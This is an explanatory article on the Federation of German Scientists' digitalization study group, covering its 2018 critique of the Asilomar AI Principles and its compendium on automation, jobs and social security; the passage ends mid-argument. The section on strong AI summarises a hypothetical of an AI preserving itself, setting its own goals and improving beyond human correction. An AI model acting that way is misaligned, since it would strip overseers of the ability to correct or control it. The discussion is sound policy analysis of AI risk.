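# The Federation of German Scientists (VDW) study groups on digitalization and technology assessment

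## The VDW, its study groups and the people behind the digitalization group

The Federation of German Scientists (Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, VDW) is an association of about 400 scholars concerned with science's responsibility for its consequences. Nuclear physicists founded it in 1959, and its first subject was nuclear disarmament. Much of its specialist work now takes place in standing study groups, where members and invited experts work unpaid on one theme. The study group "Technology Assessment of Digitalization" (the digitalization group) has examined the consequences of digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Its main products are a 2018 policy paper on the Asilomar AI Principles (23 voluntary principles for AI research and use), a compendium that grew out of a 2019 conference, and a 2025 book on AI.

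### Origins

On 12 April 1957, eighteen German nuclear scientists issued the Göttingen Declaration against the West German government's plans to arm its military, the Bundeswehr, with nuclear weapons. The signatories included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Max von Laue and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen Manifesto against nuclear weapons*, they warned of the dangers of atomic weapons and urged the country to voluntarily refrain from developing them.

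The VDW has close historical ties to Pugwash, a series of international conferences at which scientists discuss nuclear arms and global security, and which shared in the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. According to the physicist Götz Neuneck (2018), the VDW's delegate to Pugwash, a German Pugwash group formed in 1957 on the sidelines of a meeting of the German Physical Society, and the VDW was one of the results. The VDW gives 1 October 1959 as its founding date and names two American models, the Federation of American Scientists, which inspired its English name, and the Society for Social Responsibility in Science. It merged with that society's German branch in 2022. The VDW is still closely tied to Pugwash, which lists Neuneck as chair of both the VDW and the Pugwash council.

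From the 1960s on, the association gradually extended its work to other large questions, above all the development of technology, as Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues recount in *Wie wir leben wollen* ("How We Want to Live"), the digitalization group's compendium. It kept its founders' view that scientists who understand a danger before the public does have a duty to speak up while there is still time to avert it.

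Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) apply this view to AI in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that protective action has to come before a development gains so much momentum that countermeasures are useless, and they present their warning as following in the tradition of the eighteen of Göttingen. The two cases are less alike than they suggest. The specialists of 1957 spoke about their own field, and about weapons that existed, to a government facing a single decision. The eight authors in 2018 warned chiefly about strong AI, meaning AI that can learn in general and develop itself, which they acknowledged did not yet exist. None of them was a computer scientist by profession, although the historian Malte Rehbein worked with AI-based methods. Their warning may still be right, but it has to rest on its arguments because the signatories' standing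 adds little support.

### How a study group works

According to the VDW, a new topic can begin in a project group, which may later become a study group. Under the VDW's statutes (*Satzung*, 2023), the six-member board decides which groups count as study groups, and the general meeting of members must confirm the decision. Each study group then sends a member of its choosing to a working committee that assists the board. The board convenes this committee and must do so whenever a majority of the committee wants a meeting.

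The people in these groups are mostly academics. Members of the association should hold a university degree, and at least two thirds must work in research, development or teaching, or have done so for a long time. Candidates need the support of two members, and the board decides whether to admit them. Students and young researchers can join as junior members without a vote. Study groups also include researchers from other institutions. Members receive no payments from the association's funds, so they do this work alongside their jobs.

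The VDW's output includes statements, recommendations, policy briefs, papers, books and talks. Under its statutes, the association's educational purpose includes publication "in generally understandable form", which helps explain why the digitalization group writes for politicians and lay readers as well as for colleagues.

Study groups also work together on the VDW's annual conferences. In 2025 the board wanted the digitalization and European security groups to hold a joint meeting on cybersecurity. The two groups brought in the health group, and the three agreed instead to organise that year's annual conference, on AI, security and peace, according to the digitalization group's activity report, the VDW's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*. Three study groups had also prepared the 2019 conference together.

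Besides the digitalization group, three others have dealt with digital technology:

- **European Security and Peace**, active since 2017, studies conflict and cooperative security, and VDW counts digitalization among the newer risks in its field.
- **Health as Self-Determined Participation**, which began in March 2017, works on the ethics of a health policy for the public good in the digital age. The sociologist Johann Behrens has been its elected spokesperson since 2020.
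- **Education and Digitalisation** asked what new challenges education faces in what VDW calls "the so-called digital age". It worked from 2016 to 2021 under Paula Bleckmann, a professor of media education.

### Technology assessment and precaution

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on people, society and nature, meant to inform decisions about it. Assessors establish what the technology can do and who is likely to use it, then work out how it would affect people, including those who never chose to use it. These effects are hard to foresee while a technology is new, and by the time they are clear, industries and habits have formed around it and changing course is difficult.

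The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding in that early period. In EU law, it allows action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. The digitalization group adopted the EU principle at the start, and Bartosch and colleagues call it their "legal compass". They also tie it to Agenda 21, the action programme of the 1992 UN conference in Rio, and to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people should judge a decision first by its possible consequences for the future.

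Their own definition demands precautionary action rather than merely permitting it. They read the principle as a compelling call to take *all* targeted protective measures in advance, where a risk could have consequences for people or the environment that nobody can exactly predict. This leaves much less room to weigh the drawbacks of acting. The usual objection to precaution, that holding a technology back can also do harm, for instance by delaying a useful medical tool, therefore applies more strongly to their version. The principle does not settle which possible harms are plausible and grave enough to act on. That judgment is the job of technology assessment, so the group's reliance on precaution makes the quality of its assessments especially important.

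### A volunteer group and a parliamentary office

Germany already has an official body for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which serves the federal parliament. The publications on TAB's *Digital society and economy* page include a 2020 brief on autonomous weapons, 2022 reports on algorithms in digital media and on the energy consumption of digital infrastructure, and a March 2026 report on deepfakes. The digitalization group has written about several of the same subjects, and its 2018 policy paper cites a TAB report on the blurring boundary between humans and machines.

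TAB has the advantage of a standing audience of legislators, while the VDW has to win attention afresh with each publication. TAB (2016) reported in its July newsletter on a panel discussion with four members of parliament and quoted a tribute to the office as an "indispensable help", though an organization's own newsletter is likely to include such praise. TAB also has regular authors who produce reports year after year. The VDW's digitalization group met as a whole only once in 2022, though parts of it met more often, according to the VDW's report on the group for that year.

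In return, the VDW's volunteers choose their own subjects and can take sides. TAB's list is full of matters that a parliament might soon have to decide, such as electronic voting, cashless payment or the use of personnel data in public administration. No title on it concerns strong AI, the central subject of the digitalization group's first paper. Schmiedchen and colleagues say the VDW's natural task is to point out underestimated or ignored problems amid an almost religious euphoria about digital technology, a description TAB could hardly use for its own task because it serves every party in a parliament.

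Unpaid work does not guarantee the group's independence. The IT security company genua paid the whole cost of the 2025 book, and one of the book's editors, Alexander von Gernler, was already a department head at genua when the compendium appeared. The group openly thanked the company in its activity report. Nothing in the report suggests that genua influenced the content, but readers of the chapters on security should know about the connection.

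### The start of the digitalization group

Sources differ on when the digitalization study group was founded. *The World We Want to Live In* (Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues, 2022), the English edition of the compendium, gives 2016. According to the German edition (Schmiedchen and colleagues), the VDW has worked on the consequences of digitalization since 2016, but the board set up the study group in 2017 and appointed Frank Schmiedchen to lead it. The group's own activity report also gives 2017. The later date is almost certainly right. The education group did start in 2016, and the English edition probably conflates the two founding dates.

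According to the VDW, the group's task is to examine possible dangers of digitalization, networks and AI "comprehensively and critically". It asks whether, and to what extent, AI research and development threatens human life, health, safety, dignity and autonomy, or people's access to economic, social and political participation.

Versions of other questions appear in both the 2018 paper and the compendium. Who determines what is "good" when a technology reaches everybody, including those who never chose it? Which risks are people prepared to accept in exchange for the benefits, and how could the world agree on that? The 2018 paper refers to the benefits of AI in general. The compendium asks which risks people in the EU would accept to make life ever more convenient, a narrower and less flattering description of what digital technology offers.

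A group that looks for dangers will tend to find them, and Schmiedchen and colleagues guard against this to some extent by acknowledging an "enormous" potential for liberation and rejecting blanket hostility to digital technology as counterproductive. They also distinguish risks that come with a technology wherever people use it, such as the health effects of heavy use, from risks that depend on who uses it and under what political conditions, such as covert manipulation with large collections of data. The distinction is useful because a change of government or business model might remove the risk of manipulation but not the health effects of heavy use.

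### The people who led the work

Frank Schmiedchen, an economist, has headed the group since October 2017. He has worked more in government than in research. At the Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development, he ran a programme to build up local drug production from 2004 to 2014, and he has negotiated for Germany in the EU and at the United Nations. He has also taught economics and business at German universities since 1992. Heinz Stapf-Finé, a sociologist and economist, joined the group in 2017. He is professor of social policy at the Alice Salomon University in Berlin and used to head the social policy division of the German Trade Union Confederation.

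Stefan Bauberger, the philosopher in the group, is a Jesuit who worked for some years in theoretical particle physics and now teaches natural philosophy and the philosophy of science in Munich. He co-wrote the 2018 paper and wrote the compendium's chapters on the philosophy of technology and on rights for machines.

Computer scientists played a larger part in the group after the first paper. Klaus Peter Kratzer, a professor of computer science in Ulm whose fields include intelligent systems, joined in 2018. Von Gernler followed in 2019. He led research and innovation at genua, had helped to develop the free operating system OpenBSD, and was vice-president of the German Informatics Society when the compendium came out. He and Kratzer wrote the compendium's chapter on the technical foundations and limits of AI, a subject for which the group had relied heavily on outside literature in 2018 and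 now had its own specialists. Jasmin Link, a mathematician and sociologist, joined in 2020. She studies path dependence, the way earlier choices narrow later ones, and had previously worked on climate and security in Hamburg.

Kratzer, Link, Schmiedchen and Stapf-Finé edited the compendium. Kratzer, von Gernler and Schmiedchen edited the 2025 book with Martina Hafner.

### Growth and the working groups

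Eight people wrote the 2018 paper, but not every member of the group was an author. Christoph Spennemann, a lawyer, had belonged since 2017 and was not one of the eight. VDW listed 20 members in 2022 and 39 in 2025. Of the 20 members in 2022, 19 were still on the 2025 list, as were five of the eight original authors.

The VDW activity report attributes much of the growth to the work on the 2025 book. Nineteen members of the group contributed to it, about half of the 2025 list, so a good part of the new strength may consist of people who came to write or edit a chapter. Whether they stay for other work is a separate matter. In summer 2025 the group responded to its size by setting up six working groups, each with a coordinator:

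| Working group | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| AI and peace | Axel Fersen |
| Sustainable AI | Miriam Engel |
| The future of AI | Christoph Benzmüller |
| Germany as a location for AI | Frank Schmiedchen |
| AI and education | Regina Reul |
| Human and machine | Stefan Bauberger |

By mid-December 2025, only the groups on peace and on sustainable AI had met, and they discussed what they might work on. The peace group had also recorded three podcasts for both the VDW and the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a separate circle that Fersen coordinates. Bauberger's group is meant to cover all the philosophical questions around AI, and von Gernler had proposed isolation and loneliness as a possible first topic. The division into six groups was provisional, and the members planned to discuss it again, along with their topics and projects, at a meeting at the end of January 2026.

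## The 2018 policy paper on the Asilomar AI Principles

The digitalization group's first publication was a critique of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of voluntary rules from the Future of Life Institute. Scientists and entrepreneurs founded the institute in Boston in 2014 to work on existential dangers from new technology. The German version of the critique appeared in April, according to the VDW's newsletter (VDW, 2018), and the English version followed in June.

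### How the principles came about

The principles came out of "Beneficial AI", a conference the institute held in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Asilomar was already associated with scientific self-regulation. Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong* that about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there in 1975 to write guidelines that would allow them to end a voluntary pause in genetic engineering.

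According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first collected opinions on how to manage AI and drafted principles from them. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the draft. At Asilomar, small groups reworked it, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Twenty-three principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

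The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts: research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). Most principles are a single sentence, and none is binding. The organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". This aim was modest, but the digitalization group often judges the principles by the standards of a law.

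Bartosch and colleagues put the attendance at almost 1,000, which is far too high. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names 157 people, including those missing from the group photo, and the Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, counted 150. Bartosch and colleagues may have confused the participants with the signatories, since more than 1,000 AI researchers signed in the first six weeks. The mistake weakens their own case, because a smaller gathering better supports their complaint that a few people are deciding the future of everybody else.

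### From strong AI to limits in advance

Bartosch and colleagues contrast strong AI with weak AI, which simulates intelligent behaviour and can learn, but only within one area of application. A superintelligence is a strong AI that surpasses the human brain in many or all areas. Hypothetically, it would arise when a strong AI improves its own program, uses the new version to make improvements the old one could not make, and repeats the cycle. Bartosch and colleagues add that the system would have to "understand" its purpose and the design of its own code to do this.

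The group's definition of strong AI combines general learning and self-development, though a system could have one without the other. Today's language models work in many fields, so they are no longer weak AI in the group's sense, but people still decide how to train their successors.

The paper argues that strong AI is probable because AI research is growing exponentially, although its date is uncertain. It cites a survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median dates were 2022 (optimistic), 2040 (realistic) and 2075 (pessimistic). It also reports the contrary view of a German expert commission, which did not consider strong AI feasible in the foreseeable future. The paper predicts a gradual transition from weak to strong AI, mainly in places with plenty of data, money and power, whose owners might keep the results secret.

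A strong AI might hurt or even wipe out humanity without anyone intending it, as a side effect of pursuing a goal that people had given it or of preserving itself. The authors develop an example of Stephen Hawking's, in which the builders of a hydropower plant move the mammals and birds, compensate the residents and then drown 50,000 ant colonies that nobody had thought about. People might also build an AI as a weapon, and it might destroy more efficiently than they had planned. An AI might also acquire unforeseen abilities and set its own goals. From some unknown point onwards, people could no longer follow its self-improvement, even collectively, because they would always learn more slowly than the machine. They could not correct it either, so the limits have to be in place before strong AI exists.

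The first step is the weakest, because fast growth in research does not show that the research will reach a particular goal. The policy paper also notes that large computers had already exceeded the brain in raw computing power without producing strong AI. Still, the conclusion is precautionary, so it requires only that strong AI be a serious possibility, not that it be likely. The paper itself relies on this weaker premise when it discusses principle 19.

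The group's view that the transition will be gradual and perhaps secret creates a harder problem. If limits have to take effect before strong AI exists, regulators need some sign that it is close, such as a test result or an amount of computing power, and the group proposes none. This gap matters more now than in 2018 because developers already use AI systems in the research behind the next generation, and there may be no clear moment when people lose track of that work.

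To argue for acting early, the group points to nuclear arms and the climate. Nuclear powers could not rely on mutual trust, so they combined the ability to monitor each other with the ability to destroy each other. The group links this arrangement to VDW member Egon Bahr's idea of "common security". States have also accepted since 1992 that they must limit global warming, although their interests are more varied than in the nuclear case and agreement is harder. The group argues that in both cases a development can slip out of control while people still believe they are in charge.

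These comparisons support early action better than they support the "unconditional" prevention the group has in mind. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and live with some risk of war. On the climate, the group admits that economic and political interests often override the science. Inspectors can also count missiles and measure emissions, whereas the group calls the dangers of strong AI "abstract, invisible and unknown".

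The group reasons about such dangers using Jonas's rule of looking at the possible consequences first, which he called the "heuristics of fear", and his demand that people act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of real human life on earth". Bartosch and colleagues concede that this method only shows how people do *not* want to live, so they also ask for positive proposals. The method also does not rank fears, so a person who fears cancer more than superintelligence could use it to argue for faster AI research.

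### Objections to individual principles

Under principle 1, researchers should aim for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Bartosch and colleagues reply that the two are not opposites, since something undirected can be useful and something carefully directed can do harm. Their larger complaint is that nobody has settled who decides what is beneficial, and for whom. An autonomous weapon, for example, is very useful to its manufacturer. Even real gains in efficiency may lead people to lose abilities they would rather keep, and in the group's view, consumers' combined purchases cannot settle whether the gains justify the loss. This is a good objection to principle 1 as a rule, but as a statement of purpose the principle is no vaguer than the group's own demand that AI serve the common good.

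Principles 3 to 5 call for healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers, trust and transparency among researchers, and cooperation between teams so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The group doubts that goodwill can achieve this. It argues that legislators in a democracy are not the equals of scientists or industry, because they set the aims and can punish violations. Researchers mostly work for institutions that reward trust only as far as it serves profit or national security, and someone who put openness first could lose their job or go to prison. There were also no agreed safety standards yet on which to cut corners. Principle 3 does not claim that scientists and legislators are equals, but the group is right that employers may leave researchers unable to follow principles 4 and 5, even if they sincerely endorse them.

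The policy paper describes a dilemma for its own side as well. The public needs to discuss research early and openly, but publishing the algorithms makes misuse easier.

#### AI in court

Principle 8 allows an autonomous system to take part in judicial decisions if it gives a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Bartosch and colleagues consider software that could put the facts of a large case in order, propose a decision, predict whether an offender will reoffend, or in extreme cases decide alone. Courts in the United States already used software to predict reoffending, and they cite a 2016 ProPublica investigation as evidence of a clear risk of discrimination by skin colour. They also doubt that the required explanation is always possible, because learning systems can behave in ways that nobody can reconstruct from the algorithm.

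The group therefore "tends" towards a general ban on AI in judicial proceedings. It also asks for appeals to higher courts where only humans sit, and for training that warns judges against blind faith in technology. Courts would mostly need these safeguards if they did use AI, so the group seems undecided. A general ban would also be very broad. The case against using AI to predict a defendant's future from biased data is much stronger than the case against using it to sort ten thousand pages of evidence.

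EU lawmakers later drew roughly this distinction. The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Courts may use AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but the Act classes it as "high-risk" and sets conditions such as human oversight. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as those in court.

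#### The longer-term principles

Principle 19 warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", meaning limits on what AI will be able to do, not on what people should allow. Bartosch and colleagues object to the principle because they misread it as a way to avoid "red lines" for AI development. The signatories understood it to be about capabilities. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that people should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare accordingly. Dan Weld signed but was uneasy, because the principle seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Read correctly, principle 19 supports the group's case. The group is right, however, that no other principle on the list sets a red line for strong AI.

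The policy paper's criticism of principle 21 is stronger. The principle calls for planning and "mitigation efforts" against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, but such efforts can fail, and there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

Principle 22 would place "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. The authors find this wording appropriate but object that it still allows work on such AI to continue. They also object that nobody at Asilomar seems to have considered an absolute ban.

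On principle 23, which would permit superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", the VDW group asks which ideals these could be. Getting rich is a widespread ideal, and so is the literal observance of religious rules. The group estimates that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters. It then asks why people should want a superintelligence at all. It argues that even a benign one would leave humanity with only "borrowed" opportunities to take part in its own affairs, and rejects this outright. This argument about self-government would hold even if the superintelligence were perfectly safe, which makes it more distinctive than the warnings about extinction, but the group gives it only a few lines.

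### Ninety per cent for what?

The paper objects that the principles presuppose that technology may develop without limit and needs regulation only in individual cases. The VDW's newsletter singled out this objection as fundamental. Bartosch and colleagues illustrate it with the conference's voting rule, which required 90% agreement to adopt a regulating principle. They argue that, under the precautionary principle, it should instead take 90% agreement to permit a technology.

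With 100 voters, 11 opponents can stop a proposal under either rule, because only 89 votes remain. At Asilomar, 16 of the 157 people on Conn's list could have kept out a principle if everyone on the list had voted. The two rules differ in what happens after a proposal fails. The table shows this difference for 100 people who each want either to permit a technology or to restrict it.

| For permitting | For restricting | 90 votes needed to restrict | 90 votes needed to permit |
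|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 89 | 11 | Permitted | Blocked |
| 11 | 89 | Permitted | Blocked |
| 5 | 95 | Restricted | Blocked |

The rules give opposite results for every split from 11 to 89 supporters, so within that range the outcome depends on the default and not on the number of supporters. The example clearly shows how much depends on who has to persuade whom, but it is less fair as a description of Asilomar. The participants were looking for statements on which nearly everybody agreed, and a high threshold suits that purpose whether or not a statement is restrictive. Rejecting a principle also did not mean permitting what it would have restricted.

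The group's rule is open to the usual objection to precaution, because eleven people out of a hundred could block a diagnostic tool that the other 89 want. Bartosch and colleagues reply that they expect and welcome ordinary political debate about the common good below the threshold of existential risk. They also argue that precaution can drive innovation, since it gives researchers a reason to look for safer and more sustainable alternatives. They want any assessment to consider the alternatives that people passed over.

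The first reply works for the diagnostic tool only if everybody agrees that the tool is below the threshold. A dispute about strong AI would largely be about whether the risk is existential, and the group does not say who would settle it or by what majority. The second reply is plausible where a substitute exists, as with the ozone-destroying coolants that the group lists among the technologies people have given up. It helps less with strong AI, since an alternative that did everything strong AI could do would probably carry the same dangers.

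In its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute itself called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". The institute's page shows 106,385 signatories. The statement sets no percentage and does not cover strong AI below superintelligence, but it shifts the burden of persuasion to those who want to develop the technology, as the VDW group had wanted seven years earlier. Nothing indicates that the group influenced this change. The institute had already moved in this direction in 2023, when it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

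### What the group recommended

Bartosch and colleagues call for binding law. They want the precautionary principle extended explicitly to technical developments, which they call "precautionary principle 2.0", and risk and technology assessment made compulsory. Companies should bring AI to market only after adequate safety assessments, with extensive tests in realistic scenarios. International rules should cover all the relevant legal questions and include bans or moratoria where necessary. Work on these rules should start at once because they take decades to negotiate. Bartosch and colleagues also call for public research on the consequences of AI across law, ethics, the social sciences and computer science, including pilot projects in a confined space, where mistakes would do limited damage.

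Developers would deposit source code, design data and training data with state-controlled institutions to help investigators trace malfunctions. This is sensible because investigators need these records after an accident and a company may have reasons to withhold them. But the group also wants the deposits to be open to the public in the long term, which is hard to reconcile with its own warning that disclosure makes misuse easier. Confidential access for investigators would avoid much of this danger.

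The weakest proposal is to build irrevocable ethical principles into every AI. These should work in all imaginable modes of operation, and the AI must not be able to harm a person under any conceivable circumstances. The authors refer to the robot laws of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who, they note, considered his laws necessary but not sufficient. Most of the objections to the proposal appear in their own paper. They ask who could guarantee that a strong AI would not override its rules. They also note that a learning system's behaviour can be unpredictable, so there is no obvious place in the code to write a prohibition. They deny that humanity shares a set of ideals, which makes it unclear which principles the programmers should make irrevocable. A machine that may never cause harm could also hardly assist in surgery.

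A ban on strong AI would avoid these difficulties, but the group doubts that it would hold, because someone might ignore even an enforceable ban for the sake of power. The group reports that Vladimir Putin expected the first country with strong AI to rule the world, although the headline in its bibliography concerns leadership in AI generally. According to the group's history of renounced technologies, societies have usually given something up only after the damage had occurred, and some rivals took advantage of the restraint. The group replies that this cannot excuse gross negligence, which is a reason to attempt a ban but doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it.

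### A parallel critique and a later reader

*Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a German critique with much the same argument, appeared in the first 2018 issue of *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the magazine of an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. It is not independent support, because Malte Rehbein, who wrote it, also wrote the VDW paper with seven others. His article contains the voting example, the passages from Jonas and several of the open questions in nearly the same words, so the group probably took them from him.

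He is blunter when writing alone. He warns that a "Silicon Valley avant-garde" could decide how everyone else will live, and that this could end in totalitarianism. He thinks there ought to be a moratorium because law lags behind technology, but he can hardly imagine one, given the economic and political interests involved. He also infers that the signatories had nothing against autonomous weapons themselves, because principle 18 opposes only an arms race in them. He overlooks his own point that the 90% rule removes any opinion that a small minority rejects. At least one signatory, Stefano Ermon of Stanford, told the institute that he did not want his work to contribute to weapons at all.

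Blue and Hogan's article contains the clearest trace of the VDW paper in later research. They refer readers to "Stapf-Fine et al., 2018", evidently the VDW paper, for a fuller critique of the principles and repeat several of its objections. One concerns principle 12, which gives people rights over the data they generate but not over the data others collect about them. Blue and Hogan also put the attendance at more than 1,000, possibly following the same paper. They list the AI critic Meredith Whittaker among the notable absentees, although she is on Conn's list.

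Blue and Hogan's main conclusion is nearly the opposite of the VDW group's. They consider the Asilomar principles harmful because talk of superintelligence and extinction draws attention away from damage that AI already does, such as surveillance and entrenched racism, and from the companies that profit. Bartosch and colleagues thought that superintelligence had not been taken seriously enough at Asilomar. Both groups agree that people with a stake in AI should not write its rules among themselves. Blue and Hogan took this democratic objection from the VDW paper, but not its warning about strong AI. The Future of Life Institute is not known to have replied to the VDW paper.

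## The 2019 conference and the compendium on automation and opaque algorithms

The group's next project dealt mostly with digital technology already in use. The VDW held its annual conference at the University of Applied Sciences (HTW) in Berlin on 10 and 11 October 2019. The subtitle of the programme, VDW's *Die Ambivalenzen des Digitalen* (2019), contrasts new "Möglichkeits(t)räume", a pun on spaces and dreams of possibility, with losses people may or may not notice.

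The three study groups behind the conference wrote a joint position paper, *Ambivalences of the Digital*, with ten questions for discussion. One was whether people want machines to make more and more of the decisions that fundamentally affect human existence. The study groups blamed this trend on a picture of people as information-processing systems. If choosing a partner is only a calculation with a right answer, it makes sense to leave the choice to a machine that calculates better. The study groups rejected this picture, but decisions can be automated for other reasons. A bank can hand its loan decisions to software simply to save money, whatever its managers think about human nature.

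The paper's most concrete demand avoids this problem. Anyone who uses an algorithm to decide on people's life chances, at school, at work, in health care or in court, should have to disclose it, and its calculations should be comprehensible. The study groups argued that users of AI mistake correlations for causes and that the resulting misjudgments are hard to correct. Someone wrongly refused a job may then be refused a flat or a loan. However, disclosure does not guarantee comprehensibility, since a company could publish every number in a neural network without helping its customers understand how it reaches its results.

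The compendium followed in 2021, and its English edition in April 2022. The VDW published it together with the HTW, whose president, Carsten Busch, wrote in the preface that the conference had shown the need for it. The first of its three main parts covers technology and people, the second covers law and standards (including a chapter on autonomous weapons), and the third covers politics, from schools to social security. The four editors try to connect the sixteen chapters in a joint closing part. Hartmut Graßl, then chairman of the VDW, wrote in his foreword that laws lagging behind technology and the growing inequality between countries deserved more space.

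### Which jobs would go

The digitalization group had prepared an input paper on the economy, work and social affairs for the conference. VDW (2019) argued that the loss of millions of jobs causes social upheaval even if as many new ones appear, because the people who lose their jobs often aren't qualified for the new ones. They may feel cast out and become receptive to authoritarian propaganda. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of total employment, on which the compendium contains conflicting predictions.

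Rainer Engels, who wrote the compendium's chapter 14 on production and trade, is the most pessimistic. When farm work declined, people could move into industry, and later from industry into services. Digital technology affects all three sectors at once, so he expects most countries to lose more jobs than they gain unless governments intervene.

Christian Kellermann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is more cautious in chapter 15. According to studies he cites, up to half of all jobs could disappear within two decades, with transport, logistics, manufacturing and services among the most at risk. He objects that such studies often compare keyword descriptions of jobs with what AI can allegedly do. Even simple routine work requires experience that is hard to write down. Companies also adopt a working technology only if it is legal, profitable and compatible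 with the way people work.

Kellermann also doubts the optimistic view that automation lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more and companies hire again. He argues that this relies on gains in one sector spilling over into others. If machines replace labour faster than new work appears, demand for labour and average wages can fall while output rises. He expects a more polarised labour market, in which highly qualified people benefit most.

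Heinz Stapf-Finé's chapter on social security illustrates the uncertainty about jobs with a forecast that put the change in total German employment anywhere between a loss of 4.8% and a gain of 5.5%. The Institute for Employment Research estimated in 2015 that about 15% of employees were in occupations with a high potential for replacement by computers, 45% in those with a medium potential and 40% in those with a low one. In an insurance company's survey, 60% of respondents feared that digitalization would cost jobs in Germany, but 72% thought their own job was safe.

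In the closing part, Schmiedchen and colleagues are much more definite. They expect automation to affect mainly office workers and people with intermediate education, and conclude that, for the first time since the 19th century, most of the jobs lost will be women's. They refer to chapter 15, but Kellermann doesn't discuss women there, and men hold most of the jobs in several of the occupations he lists as most endangered. Stapf-Finé cites an American study in which people with a bachelor's degree were more exposed to AI than those with less education. The editors' conclusion would follow if office jobs went first and women held most of them, but they give no figures for either.

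These chapters predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the prediction about office work now looks more accurate than Kellermann's doubts about it. He thought that much work was safe because nobody could formalise it, but language models learn from examples, so they can produce a good letter or a useful summary without anyone writing down the rules. His other conditions still matter, because a model that can do most of a clerk's tasks may replace the clerk or leave the clerk with more cases to handle.

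### How wealth would move, and who would pay

Engels expects automation to bring factories back to rich countries. Once machines do most of the work, low wages are a weaker reason to produce abroad, and manufacturers gain more from political stability and from being close to their customers. He cites a survey of 655 manufacturers in 16 industrialised countries, in which moves back home were almost as common as moves abroad (18% against 21%). Poorer countries would lose the kind of factory jobs that had made other countries rich, and in Africa this would happen as the population grew from 1.2 billion in 2015 to about 2.5 billion in 2050.

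His evidence is mixed, since he also reports that communication technology could lengthen supply chains and that the UN's trade and development body considered the overall effect unclear. His most striking figure is an estimate that 16% to 26% of world goods exports could change their country of production within five years, but it concerns companies' reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is weak evidence about automation.

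The editors nevertheless predict that wealth will probably shift to North America, Europe, and South and Southeast Asia. South and Southeast Asia is an odd choice. East Asia would fit Engels's chapter better, because he names China, the United States and the EU as the decisive economic powers and describes India as facing massive disruption in its labour market.

For social security, the difficulty is that contributions depend largely on wages. A company that replaces half its staff with machines pays less into the system, although it may produce as much as before. The 2019 input paper therefore proposed drawing more on energy consumption, capital income and wealth. It also called for a common European unemployment insurance. Stapf-Finé discusses a levy on a company's entire value added, and supports several other reforms:

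- Pension insurance should cover everybody who works, including the self-employed and people who find jobs through online platforms.
- Health and long-term care insurance should also cover everybody, with contributions from all kinds of income. Private insurance could no longer replace the public system.
- A share of each payment to a platform worker should go into a personal social security account, which an international body could manage and pass on to the national system. He credits this model of "digital social security" to a 2019 work by Weber.

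He rejects an unconditional basic income because it would be very expensive, would pay the same sum to people with different needs, and might subsidise employers who pay badly. He would rather share the gains through shorter working weeks. He cites an estimate that average lifetime working time fell from 153,000 hours in 1800 to 48,000 in 2010 and could reach 35,000 by 2100.

Covering platform workers makes sense whether total employment rises or falls, because people would still move between jobs, self-employment and caring for relatives. The new sources of funding are harder to secure. A levy on value added would also fall on companies that invest in better machines without dismissing anyone, and large digital companies can shift their profits abroad. Stapf-Finé acknowledges that an EU tax on internet companies failed, partly because governments feared American retaliation.

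### Lock-in

Jasmin Link explains in her chapter why such decisions become harder with time. She defines a path-dependent process as one that reinforces itself and tends towards lock-in, a state in which things change only in small steps or not at all.

Her main example is the QWERTY keyboard. On early typewriters, neighbouring type bars tended to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession, so the designers separated letters that often occur together. Secretaries learned this layout, employers bought the machines their secretaries could use, and schools taught what employers wanted. A different layout would have meant retraining people and writing off equipment, so computer keyboards kept the layout even though computers have no type bars.

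Link illustrates the importance of early events with an urn containing one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from 50% to 67%. When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red one raises the share to only 50.5%. The proportions therefore settle, but nobody can predict at the start where.

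She adds that the majority colour becomes more and more likely to be drawn, which is a mistake. With two red balls and one blue, the next draw raises the share of red to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. On average it stays where it was:

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

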